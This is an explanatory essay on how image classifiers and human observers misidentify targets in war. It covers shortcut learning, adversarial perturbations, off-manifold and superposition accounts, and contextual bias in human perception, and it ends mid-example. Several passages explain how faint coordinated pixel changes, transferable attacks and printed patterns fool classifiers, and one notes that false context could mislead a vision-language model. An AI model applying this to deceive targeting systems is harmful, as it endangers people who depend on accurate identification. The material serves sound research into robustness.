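# Humanlike and Alien Errors: How Machine Classifiers and People Misperceive in War

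## What makes an error humanlike or alien?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a set of categories. Armed forces use classifiers, or want to, to pick out tanks, trucks and aircraft in images from drones, satellites and vehicles, mostly because there are so many images to analyse. Military vehicles carry more and more sensors, and Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that the resulting stream of data makes automatic analysis necessary.

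Soldiers do the same job by eye, and they too mistake friends for enemies and civilians for combatants. But some machine mistakes look nothing like theirs. French, in *War and Technology*, a chapter on military ethics, recounts how researchers at MIT got a Google classifier to identify a turtle as a rifle, a mistake no sentry would make. French suspects that such errors may be harder to guard against than the familiar human kind. The worry is reasonable, but it combines several ideas that need to be separated before they can be tested against evidence.

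### From pixels to a category

Take an aerial image of a single vehicle, 128 pixels on each side. To the program, a grey image of that size is a list of 16,384 brightness values. The classifier, nowadays usually a neural network, puts those numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic and ends up with one score for each category. A standard last step turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(category k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

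The category with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. If tank gets 0.94, truck 0.05 and car 0.01, the operator's screen shows "tank, 94%".

The formula makes the probabilities add up to one over the listed categories, whatever the image contains. If the image shows a combine harvester, this classifier will still divide the full 100% among tank, truck and car. The formula also doesn't guarantee that answers with 94% confidence are right 94% of the time. Engineers have to check that against data, and the gap between confidence and accuracy can be large.

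Engineers train the network to classify images instead of writing the rule by hand. They collect correctly labeled images and gradually adjust the network's internal numbers so that the correct label gets a higher probability. They then test the network on images held back from the same collection. The resulting rule scores well on that collection, but it isn't always the rule they intended.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated the answer. It had learned to use position instead of shape. Position was a shortcut,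 meaning a cue that worked in training but does not define the object. Testing the network only on pictures with the same layout could not have exposed the shortcut, because it works on those pictures too.

### Input, cause and judgement

A humanlike error is a mistake that a competent person could make on the same evidence and that others find understandable. An alien error is one that no competent person would make on the same evidence, because it rests on features people do not see or use.

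Both definitions depend on the terms "competent" and "same evidence", and it's easy to apply either unfairly. The legal scholar Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and never gives in to bad emotions, and that no such soldier exists. The fair standard of competence is how real trained people perform. A mistake will also seem more stupid than it was if the critic sees a sharp photograph but the classifier had only a blurred patch 45 pixels wide.

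Even with a fair baseline, people who call an error "alien" may be talking about the input, the cause or the judgement.

Errors can be sorted by whether the input image is unlike the training data. Engineers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift. Real images occupy only a small region of all possible pixel patterns, called the data manifold, and almost any random arrangement of pixels is static. An off-manifold input lies outside this region, where training gave the network little or no guidance.

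An input can be unfamiliar to a machine but ordinary to a person. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that "out of distribution" has no clear meaning for people, who learn from a lifetime of seeing rather than a finite training set. Other inputs can be hard for both machines and people. Alblas and colleagues tested a general-purpose model, with no special training on military vehicles, on 289 vehicle images from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model got 81% right on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, and they attributed the variation to video quality. People might also have struggled with the third video, so the low score alone doesn't show whether the model's errors were alien.

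Asking about the cause means asking which feature drove the answer. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives a good reason to keep this question separate from the question about the input. Shaya trained a network on radar images of ten types of military vehicle from the public MSTAR collection, and it reached 99.1% accuracy. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, leaving a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide, and trained the network again from scratch. It still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

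That proves that a network can get the answer from the ground. It doesn't prove that the normal network ignores the vehicle, which is enough by itself for 98.5% accuracy. Belloni and colleagues, whom Shaya cites, found that networks do use the ground. When they hid it from an already trained classifier, accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. With the ground visible, the classifier had been mostly right about familiar images, but at least partly for the wrong reason.

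On a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya's network scored 96.8% in the kinds of terrain it had trained on but only 22.8% in new ones. Hiding the background raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. A human observer who had seen a truck on sandstone would have no trouble recognizing it beside a factory.

Unlike background, some causes of machine error are invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced many of these errors to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the category in the data but that a tiny change can reverse. Such a change, called a perturbation, is often too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples and the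 Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) retells the best-known one, in which a classifier labeled a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after invisible changes to its pixels.

Buckner argues that a network's odd verdict might sometimes be correct, because the network may detect a real pattern that people miss, just as some birds see real colour contrasts in plumage that people can't. The patterns could instead be artifacts, Buckner suggests, which are useful for prediction but partly produced by the equipment, as lens flare is in a photograph. There is often no fact about what a doctored picture "really" shows. War is simpler, because the object in the field either is a tank or isn't. A classifier can therefore reach the right answer from an alien cause, and its answer is an alien error only if it is wrong.

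The last consideration is judgement, or whether a person would excuse the mistake. People usually judge from the answer alone, so they can miss the cause. Suppose a network mistakes a T-72 tank for a T-62 because of the soil around it. An officer forgives the mistake because the two tanks look alike, although no officer would have used the soil to identify the tank. Names for errors can mislead in the same way. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), on medical diagnosis, notes that doctors and language models both show "anchoring", or sticking with a first impression. The model's anchoring probably comes from the content and order of the prompt, and the shared label does not prove that doctors and models fail on the same patients.

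### Who is fooled

The simplest way to compare people and machines is to give both the same scene and see which ones get it wrong. The examples in this table are invented.

| | The classifier is wrong | The classifier is right |
|---|---|---|
| The person is wrong | An inflatable tank stands in a field. The drone's classifier and the analyst both report a tank. | Headquarters wrongly warns a crew that enemy armour is on the road. The crew takes friendly trucks for the enemy column; the classifier labels them as trucks. |
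| The person is right | A faint printed pattern covers the roof of a bus. The analyst sees a bus; the classifier returns "rocket launcher, 97%". | A tank crosses open ground on a clear morning. Both report a tank. |

The crew on the road is misled by false context, which is believable but wrong background information that changes how people interpret evidence. The classifier avoids this error only because it received no background information. A vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text and can describe and reason about a scene, could receive the same false warning in its instructions and might then make the same mistake as the crew.

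The table also sorts errors by outcome, so it can group errors that have different causes. The inflatable tank might fool the analyst because of its outline and the classifier because of the churned mud around it.

With enough images, the table turns into a measurement. Suppose a person and a classifier are each right 90% of the time. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, both would be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82% by luck. Error consistency measures how far two observers fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

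error consistency = (observed match − match expected by luck) / (1 − match expected by luck)

If the two actually match on 91% of images, the result is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of zero means no more overlap than chance would produce, and a score of one means they fail on exactly the same images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) explains that errors matter so much here because, when both observers are nearly always right, their shared successes reveal little about how either one works.

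### The claim that strange errors are worse

The best-known general statement of the worry is *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, January 2025), an essay that starts with the safeguards people have built against each other's errors. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterward. These safeguards work because human mistakes follow a pattern. People make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and make more of them when tired. The mistakes also cluster, so someone who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others. And people will often admit when they don't know something.

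Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones. They are weird and don't cluster around particular topics, and a model's confidence may be as high for an absurd answer as for a true one. Safeguards built for human mistakes therefore work poorly against them. Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the weirdness is more human than it looks, since rewording a question can change the results of an opinion poll as well as a chatbot's answer.

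The essay is mainly about language models, and newer work on them gives its claims mixed support. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models' errors on reasoning puzzles fell into humanlike categories, which counts against the essay's claim that their errors are weird. Its claim about doubt holds up better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the typical failure as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", though "plausible" fits poorly with "weird". In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models that rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam could pick out the very hardest, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success.

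The essay's claim about clustering looks like its weakest. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, found that small language models tend to fail in a few repetitive ways. Three simple filters caught 75% of the faulty programs from one model writing TypeScript code, although the full set of filters caught only 4% for another model. In mathematics, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that language models' errors formed tighter clusters than people's. Neither result quite refutes Schneier and Sanders, who meant clustering by *topic*, because a model could make the same few kinds of mistake across every subject.

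For image classifiers, it is more useful to ask whether errors cluster by conditions, and sometimes they clearly do. Shaya varied the steepness of the radar's downward view while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Someone who knows the training and viewing angles can therefore predict when errors are more likely, without knowing how the network works internally.

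The military version of the claim puts more emphasis on explanation. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton expects the added difficulty to come from the nature of the errors and the limits on explaining them, not from the fact that errors happen. Together, these writers claim that strangeness makes errors harder to anticipate, explain and guard against. An error could easily pose one of these difficulties without the others, so each needs its own test.

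Anticipating an error means saying beforehand where it is likely to happen. The claim that machine errors are harder to anticipate than human ones gains support if operators who know a system well still predict its failures worse than a colleague's, or if the system fails on scenes that nobody would have flagged as difficult. The claim is weaker if failures occur mostly in conditions that crews learn to recognise in time, such as a new angle or new terrain.

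A good explanation after an error identifies the feature that caused the wrong answer, and changing that feature should change the answer. If investigators can rarely find such explanations for classifier errors, or if their methods point to different features for the same mistake, that supports the claim that these errors are alien. But the comparison must also consider how well inquiries explain human misidentifications, since a gunner's sincere account may not give the true cause.

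Guarding against errors means preventing them or catching them before they do harm. Here the claim predicts that familiar measures, such as a second observer or a rule to hold fire when unsure, remove a smaller share of machine errors than of human ones. High confidence in wrong answers would support this prediction. So would common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once from one shared cause. Scharre (2016) fears such failures in fleets of identical weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. However, the strangeness of alien errors could make them easier to catch. An analyst who looks at the bus will reject "rocket launcher" at once, whereas the inflatable tank will fool a second analyst as easily as it fooled the first. This part of the claim is wrong if human checkers catch more alien errors than humanlike ones under combat conditions, with little time and a machine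 reporting 97% confidence.

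## Why do classifiers fail on changes that people ignore?

Researchers have known since 2013 that a neural network can label a picture correctly and then mislabel it after a change too faint for people to see, but they still disagree about why. The answer matters for anticipating these errors, because different explanations imply different things about where the errors should occur and whether they happen by accident or only when someone causes them.

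### How tiny changes add up

Part of the answer is simple addition. Imagine a very basic classifier that separates tanks from trucks in images of 100 by 100 pixels. It multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values x by a weight w, which is either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results to a constant b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

A positive score means "tank" and a negative score means "truck". One image of a tank scores +2. If the score is the difference between the two categories' values in the confidence formula, +2 gives 88% confidence for "tank".

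A shift of 0.03 in a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about eight of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image. If every pixel shifts by that much in whichever direction lowers the score, each one lowers it by only 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, but ten thousand of them lower it by 3. The score drops to −1, and the classifier now answers "truck" with 73% confidence.

If the shifts have the same size but random directions, most of them cancel out. Their total is typically 0.0003 × √10,000, or 0.03, so the score stays very close to 2. The coordinated change moves the score a hundred times as far, although each pixel changes by the same amount. This gap grows with the number of pixels. If an image has four times as many pixels and the weights stay the same size, the coordinated effect quadruples to 12, while the random one only doubles to 0.06.

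Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this as the main cause of adversarial examples. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the complicated, sharply curved way in which networks respond to their inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks respond too much like the simple sum above, partly because engineers build them that way to make training easier. Their clearest demonstration used such a sum, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under a coordinated change of 0.25 per pixel, which is visible but leaves the digits readable.

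A year earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that random changes fool classifiers much less effectively than coordinated ones. When they covered digits in random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, 51% were still classified correctly. Coordinated changes about one-sixteenth as strong fooled the targeted classifiers every time. Ordinary sensor noise is therefore unlikely to produce the most damaging combination of changes, but an opponent can find it by searching.

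The sum only partly explains how real networks behave, though. Many modern networks respond in straight-line pieces joined at bends, and the linear explanation assumes that a picture and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the two pictures lay on different pieces, with more bends in the harmful direction than in a random one. Even where the sum works, it shows how faint changes can have a large total effect, but not why the harmful combinations mean nothing to people.

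### Leaving the region of real images

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" close to real images, where random sampling would hardly ever find them. Later researchers developed this idea into the off-manifold account.

The data manifold, the set of images a camera could plausibly produce, is like a sheet of paper floating in a room that contains every possible pixel pattern. Moving along the paper gradually changes the side from which a tank is seen, or turns it into a different vehicle. Moving slightly off the paper gives a picture that still looks like the same tank to a person, but has a combination of pixel values that no camera would record. All the training images lie on the paper, so training corrects the network's answers there and leaves its answers just above and below the paper largely to chance.

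To test whether adversarial changes push images off the manifold, the set of all genuine images, researchers need to know where the manifold lies. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made their own images so that they would know. Their program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then moved, sheared, resized and rotated them. They attacked a classifier with small pixel changes and searched for the genuine letter image closest to each altered one, which was almost always the original. The changes had therefore moved the images off the manifold almost at a right angle, and hardly at all towards other possible letters.

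Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold, by changing settings such as rotation instead of changing the pixels directly. These examples existed but were much harder to find. They amounted to generalization errors, the ordinary mistakes a classifier makes on pictures it hasn't seen before.

That still doesn't explain why the wrong answer lies so close to the paper. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offer an explanation based on how training shapes the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes from one category to another. Most people imagine this boundary as a wall standing on the paper, with cats on one side and guacamole (their example) on the other. Turning a cat image into an adversarial example would then mean moving it a long way across the paper to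 reach the wall.

In the dimpled manifold model, the boundary is more like a second sheet that lies almost flat against the first. Early in training, it moves close to the paper everywhere. Then it develops shallow dimples, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole. This is an easy way to get every training image onto its correct side, because the network can use the empty space off the paper, where there are no training images. The drawback is that a tiny step straight down takes any cat across the boundary. The model also explains why the perturbation looks like static and not like guacamole, since the step is at right angles to the direction of real guacamole.

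Shamir and colleagues could observe both stages in two- and three-dimensional examples. With real photographs, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly and then levelled off. This fits the model but is much weaker evidence, because the starting distance was already small and other processes could produce the same curve.

### The curve experiment

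Photographs are a poor test of the off-manifold account because nobody can say for certain whether a slightly altered photograph has left the manifold, since different lenses and file compression also alter pixels. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) avoided this problem by training a network on a task that is simple to state but hard to do well. The network had to classify 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curves by whether the curve crosses itself.

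A program generated each curve from 1,200 numbers, which set the strength, frequency and phase of a set of waves. It used those numbers to draw the picture and compute the correct label, so no labels were wrong and the supply of data was practically unlimited. Kindermans and Staats trained the network on about 66 million curves without repeating any, some 55 times the number of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network was 98.75% accurate on new curves.

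Most of the network's remaining mistakes were reasonable. Kindermans and Staats measured how much they had to change each curve's numbers before the true answer changed. The smallest change they tried was enough for about 6% of all curves, compared with 53% of the curves the network got wrong. These drawings had a tiny loop or a near miss, which people also find hard.

A coordinated change to the pixels that was very hard to spot then cut the network's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. A program that answered "doesn't cross" every time would have scored about 65%. The network now failed on easy curves as readily as on hard ones, including curves with a big, obvious crossing. These mistakes fit the definition of alien errors very well.

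For the comparison, Kindermans and Staats confined the changes to the manifold. They altered the 1,200 numbers in the direction that most misled the network, redrew the curve and recomputed the correct answer. Accuracy stayed at 94.8%. The remaining errors tended to involve curves that people also found ambiguous, which made the errors seem excusable.

Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of on-manifold change, the largest 256 times the smallest, and the worst result at any size was 94.8%. Larger changes often turned the curve into an easier one. These results count against the objection that the on-manifold change was simply too small, although the sizes of the two kinds of change can't be matched directly because one is measured in brightness and the other in wave settings.

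They also tried changing the training data instead of the picture. They trained a new network on curves with random noise over every pixel, so that slightly altered drawings no longer fell outside its training data. The pixel change that had cut accuracy to 12.86% now left it at 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly on hard curves. Goodfellow and colleagues had found noise almost useless when they trained networks on handwritten digits, but their noise was no larger than the perturbation, while the noise in the curve experiment was 32 times as large by overall magnitude.

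This is good evidence that leaving the manifold caused most of the inexcusable errors in this task, but it doesn't justify expecting the same results from photographs. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the drawings and kept the change per pixel the same, accuracy after noise training fell from 92.84% to 88.52%. Larger images have more directions that lead off the manifold, and the training has to cover all of them. Noise training had also helped less in earlier work on photographs.

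*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also gives direct evidence against a purely off-manifold explanation. The study used networks that generate realistic images to approximate the manifold, and searched for harmful changes among the images those networks could produce. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, these changes cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 3.41%, compared with 5.39% for pixel changes. On handwritten digits, pixel changes did more damage, leaving accuracy at 3.92%, compared with 10.74% for on-manifold changes. On ImageNet, both kinds reduced accuracy to almost zero.

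The generated images could differ a good deal from the originals, so Xiao and colleagues also tested changes of limited size. Accuracy fell to 12% when they allowed changes only along the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, and to 22% when they used the 500 directions of least variation. This suggests that changes along natural directions can fool classifiers too, although 500 straight directions only roughly approximate a curved manifold.

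The amount of training data probably explains some of the conflict. Kindermans and Staats had 66 million perfectly labelled pictures for teaching one simple distinction. When they trained the same network on only about 33,000, its accuracy on ordinary curves was 89.35%, with more than eight times as many mistakes as after training on the full set. A classifier trained on little data has gaps on the manifold as well as off it. Few armed forces will ever have 66 million correctly labelled images of enemy vehicles, so most should expect both kinds of gap.

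### Real patterns that people can't see

The off-manifold account treats the network's response to a perturbation as a kind of accident. Ilyas and colleagues, whose idea of non-robust features came up earlier, think the network is responding to something real. Their definition can be written in two lines. Take two categories, coded y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature f(x) be any number computed from the image x. The feature is useful if, on average, it agrees with the label:

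E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst small change δ that an opponent could make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label, but small changes to the input can make it unreliable. Standard training rewards only correct prediction, so it does not favor ears and tails over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to teach a network from such patterns alone. For example, they would take a photograph of a dog, add a faint perturbation that made an existing classifier classify it as a cat, and relabel it "cat". They did this throughout CIFAR-10, choosing the new labels at random, and trained a new network on the result. The collection looked mislabelled to a person, yet the new network correctly classified 63.3% of normal photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3%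 for a network trained in the ordinary way.

A harder version of the experiment gave every image in a category the same wrong label, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned to match visible shapes to these labels would have done worse than chance on normal photographs, but the trained network scored 43.7% on them. The faint patterns must have carried information that also exists in untouched photographs. Networks trained on similar data would learn the same patterns, which would explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

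Shamir and colleagues interpret the same experiment geometrically. In their account, the perturbations push all the cats slightly below the sheet of paper and all the guacamole slightly above it. A new network trained on these displaced images with swapped labels learns nearly the same boundary as the first, so it classifies the original images well. They consider the two explanations complementary and suggest that non-robust features correspond roughly to directions off the manifold.

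The two readings differ on whether the hidden patterns are real features of the world or mainly products of one way of training networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness, in which a useful pattern should remain useful under different training methods, not only when a network learns from labelled pictures. The paper concludes, as its title states, that adversarial examples are not real features. Ilyas and colleagues had already shown that their results hold when the network's design changes, but that is a smaller change than a new training method.

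*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the static may also contain shapes people can recognize. For each of 200 photographs, the researchers averaged perturbations computed from 270 different networks. Much of the static cancelled out, leaving faint shapes such as the outline of a shark. When participants saw only these averaged perturbations, scaled up to be visible, they picked the right object out of 20 possibilities 80.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

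The shapes in the perturbations were mostly negatives of the original object, so adding them reduced its contrast. The part of the perturbation inside the object's outline cut average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, while the part outside left it at 60% or higher. At least some of the effect therefore comes from weakening the same features that people use, by an amount too small to matter to them. This makes the cause of these errors a little less alien, though not the result. These findings don't establish whether people respond to such perturbations at normal strength.

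### When is an odd answer a mistake?

If the patterns are real, a network might sometimes be right to use them. Buckner, who raised that possibility, connects it to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. The evidence supports both descriptions equally, yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have a long habit of using it. Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, replied that evolution had prepared people to notice properties that helped their ancestors survive.

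Buckner thinks Quine's answer gives people a reason to trust the patterns they notice, but doesn't justify dismissing those they don't notice. Networks have predicted how proteins fold much better than earlier methods, possibly by using patterns spread across the whole molecule that no person can grasp and that evolution never prepared anyone to see.

A pattern can predict something reliably and still be an artifact. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where the flickering sunlight reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. During that period, the aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest. For patterns that networks find, Buckner suggests checking whether very different methods find the same pattern and whether changing it changes anything else in the world. Even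 then, whether something counts as an artifact depends on what the user wants to know.

Shaya's radar images of military vehicles show why purpose matters. The bare ground alone was often enough to identify the vehicle type, so the ground is a useful clue within that collection. Comparing different networks wouldn't expose their reliance on it, since they would all train on the same images. Buckner's other check works better, because moving a tank onto different soil doesn't turn it into another vehicle.

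In war, non-robust features might be real properties of enemy tanks and still be a bad basis for targeting, because the enemy can reverse them with little effort. Scientists who classify proteins don't face an adversary trying to fool the classifier. Buckner's argument therefore gives scientists a much stronger reason to take strange patterns seriously than it gives anyone facing an opponent.

### Too many features for too few neurons

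None of these accounts describes what happens inside the network. Newer work tries to do so with an idea called superposition. A network layer is a set of neurons, each holding one number. Researchers commonly think of a feature, such as "wheels" or "grass", as a direction in the space those numbers define. If a layer has as many neurons as features, every feature can have its own direction at right angles to the rest. If there are more features than neurons, some directions must overlap, and this overlap is called superposition. It is common. For example, ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet categories using only 512 numbers.

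Overlap means that features interfere with each other. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction scaled to length one, the network's reading of feature j is

reading = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other features i

The last part is interference. On a normal image it stays small, because only a few features are active at a time. A perturbation can activate many at once. Suppose "tank tracks" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, and a perturbation raises all 50 by 0.2. The reading for "tank tracks" goes up by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as if the image contained tracks. Small effects add up here as they did in the pixel example, but inside the network. The perturbation looks meaningless, perhaps because the many features it raises have nothing in common except their overlap with "tank tracks".

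Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Increasing superposition made the networks easier to fool, except for a dip in vulnerability at the point where features settled into opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist perturbations reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in a real image classifier, because nobody knows how to raise or lower superposition there, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They found that adversarial examples activated many more features than normal photographs did, about 2.8 times as many in the last layer under the stronger of two attacks. That fits the theory, but they acknowledge that other causes may also contribute.

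In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the theory to predict particular perturbations. For small networks, they calculated the most harmful change from the overlaps between features, then ran a standard attack to find one without that information. The two changes had nearly the same direction, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where random directions score 0. When a network had enough room to keep all its features apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

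They also found a reason attacks carry over from one network to another. When features in the training data appeared independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. When certain features strongly tended to appear together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks carried over. If that holds for larger systems, buying classifiers from two suppliers would give little protection against both failing in the same way when the suppliers trained on similar images.

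The results for real photographs are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a bottleneck near the end of an image classifier, so it had to represent ten categories with as few as two numbers. In one attack that made the network classify a truck as a car, the perturbation also pushed it away from "horse" and towards "ship", as the overlaps predicted. Across many attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two numbers but only 0.16 with ten. The two-number bottleneck also reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 58.7%, so the theory's predictions were most accurate for a network that classified poorly. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't the only possible cause.

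Superposition can also be combined with the earlier accounts. Stevinson and colleagues expect these perturbations to leave the manifold, because real images don't activate features in such combinations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links superposition to non-robust features. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and trained it to resist perturbations. The network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left it fewer to represent. This is not very surprising, since the strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones and the network only had to reproduce its input, not classify it.

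These studies suggest that alien errors follow regular patterns. Someone who knows how a small network is arranged internally can predict the harmful change almost exactly. An operator in the field doesn't know this, but an enemy who has stolen or copied the classifier might.

### Misleading cues in plain sight

Shortcuts cause a different kind of failure that can happen without an opponent. The misleading cue is visible, but people ignore it because it has nothing to do with what the object is.

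Texture is the best-known example. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues showed people and classifiers pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people went by shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network trained on ImageNet did so only 22% of the time and otherwise went by texture. Both cues had worked in training, where cats have cat fur, and texture was apparently easier to learn. The preference wasn't built into the network's design, because the same design went by shape 81% of the time after it was retrained on pictures with scrambled textures.

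Changing the background can also mislead a classifier. *Noise or Signal* (2020) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other scenes. With the most misleading backgrounds, classifiers could misclassify up to 87.5% of pictures, even though they could recognize the object on its own. People also use backgrounds, often to their benefit, but a background rarely makes them misidentify an object they can see clearly.

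These experiments used edited pictures, but classifiers also fail on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues presented ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs of familiar objects and animals. A classifier labelled a dragonfly in one of them a "manhole cover" with 99% confidence. Another classifier, of a different design from the one used to choose the pictures, identified only about 2% of them correctly.

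Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that a standard network had got wrong, so that figure doesn't mean that classifiers fail on 98% of difficult scenes. It does show that the failures are shared, because other networks also got these photographs wrong. People have little trouble with most of them.

Newer models do far better on this test. In 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI compared an older ImageNet classifier with CLIP, a model they had trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet. Both scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on ImageNet-A the older classifier scored 2.7% and CLIP scored 77.1%. A year later, Google's CoCa model reached 90.2%. The preference for texture has shrunk as well. In 2023, ViT-22B, a very large Google model, classified images by shape 87% of the time, much closer to the human figure. General-purpose models have improved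 a great deal since then, so the best current systems would probably have little difficulty with either test.

The two models in the CLIP comparison were equally accurate on ordinary pictures, so no one could have predicted from their normal test scores that one model's accuracy would drop sharply on unusual photographs. Broader training data seems to account for much of the difference by breaking many of the accidental links between objects and their surroundings.

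Progress against deliberate pixel changes has been slower. Ordinary classifiers correctly label nearly all unaltered images in the CIFAR-10 collection, but the best accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 under a standard attack was about 74%, from a network trained specially to resist such attacks. Good scores on everyday photographs also don't automatically carry over to military sensors. The internet has plenty of pictures of dragonflies on unusual backgrounds, but very few labelled radar images of vehicles in unfamiliar terrain, where Shaya's network did so badly.

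## How does plausible but false context mislead people?

People rely on background too, and it usually helps them. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed people a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly flashed a drawing of an object. They recognised about 80% of the objects that suited the scene, such as a loaf of bread, but only about 40% of those that didn't, such as a mailbox. The glimpse was too short for them to be sure what the object was, so they relied on what they expected to find in a kitchen.

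Expectation can also override what the eyes take in. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, in *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), mixed trick playing cards, such as a red six of spades, with normal ones. They showed each card for longer and longer until the viewer named it correctly. Normal cards took 28 milliseconds on average and trick cards took 114. At the shorter exposures, people often mistook a trick card for a normal one with complete confidence, for example calling the red six of spades a six of hearts. Their experience with normal cards gave them good reason to expect black spades, but the experimenters had made that expectation false without telling them.

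### Good reasoning from a false start

In the 1860s the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, in which the brain works out the likeliest cause of what reaches the senses. Psychologists now often express this idea with Bayes' rule, a formula for combining an expectation with new evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

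The odds before seeing the evidence come from context. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false.

Suppose a ship's crew picks up an unknown aircraft. False reports of an imminent air attack have put the odds that it is hostile at 9 to 1, or 90%. The crew then notices something reassuring, perhaps that the aircraft is climbing steadily, which is four times likelier from an airliner than from an attacker. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/4:

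9 × 1/4 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%

Now suppose the crew had known the true odds for aircraft on that route, 1 to 99:

1/99 × 1/4 = 1/396, which is a probability of 1/397, or about 0.25%

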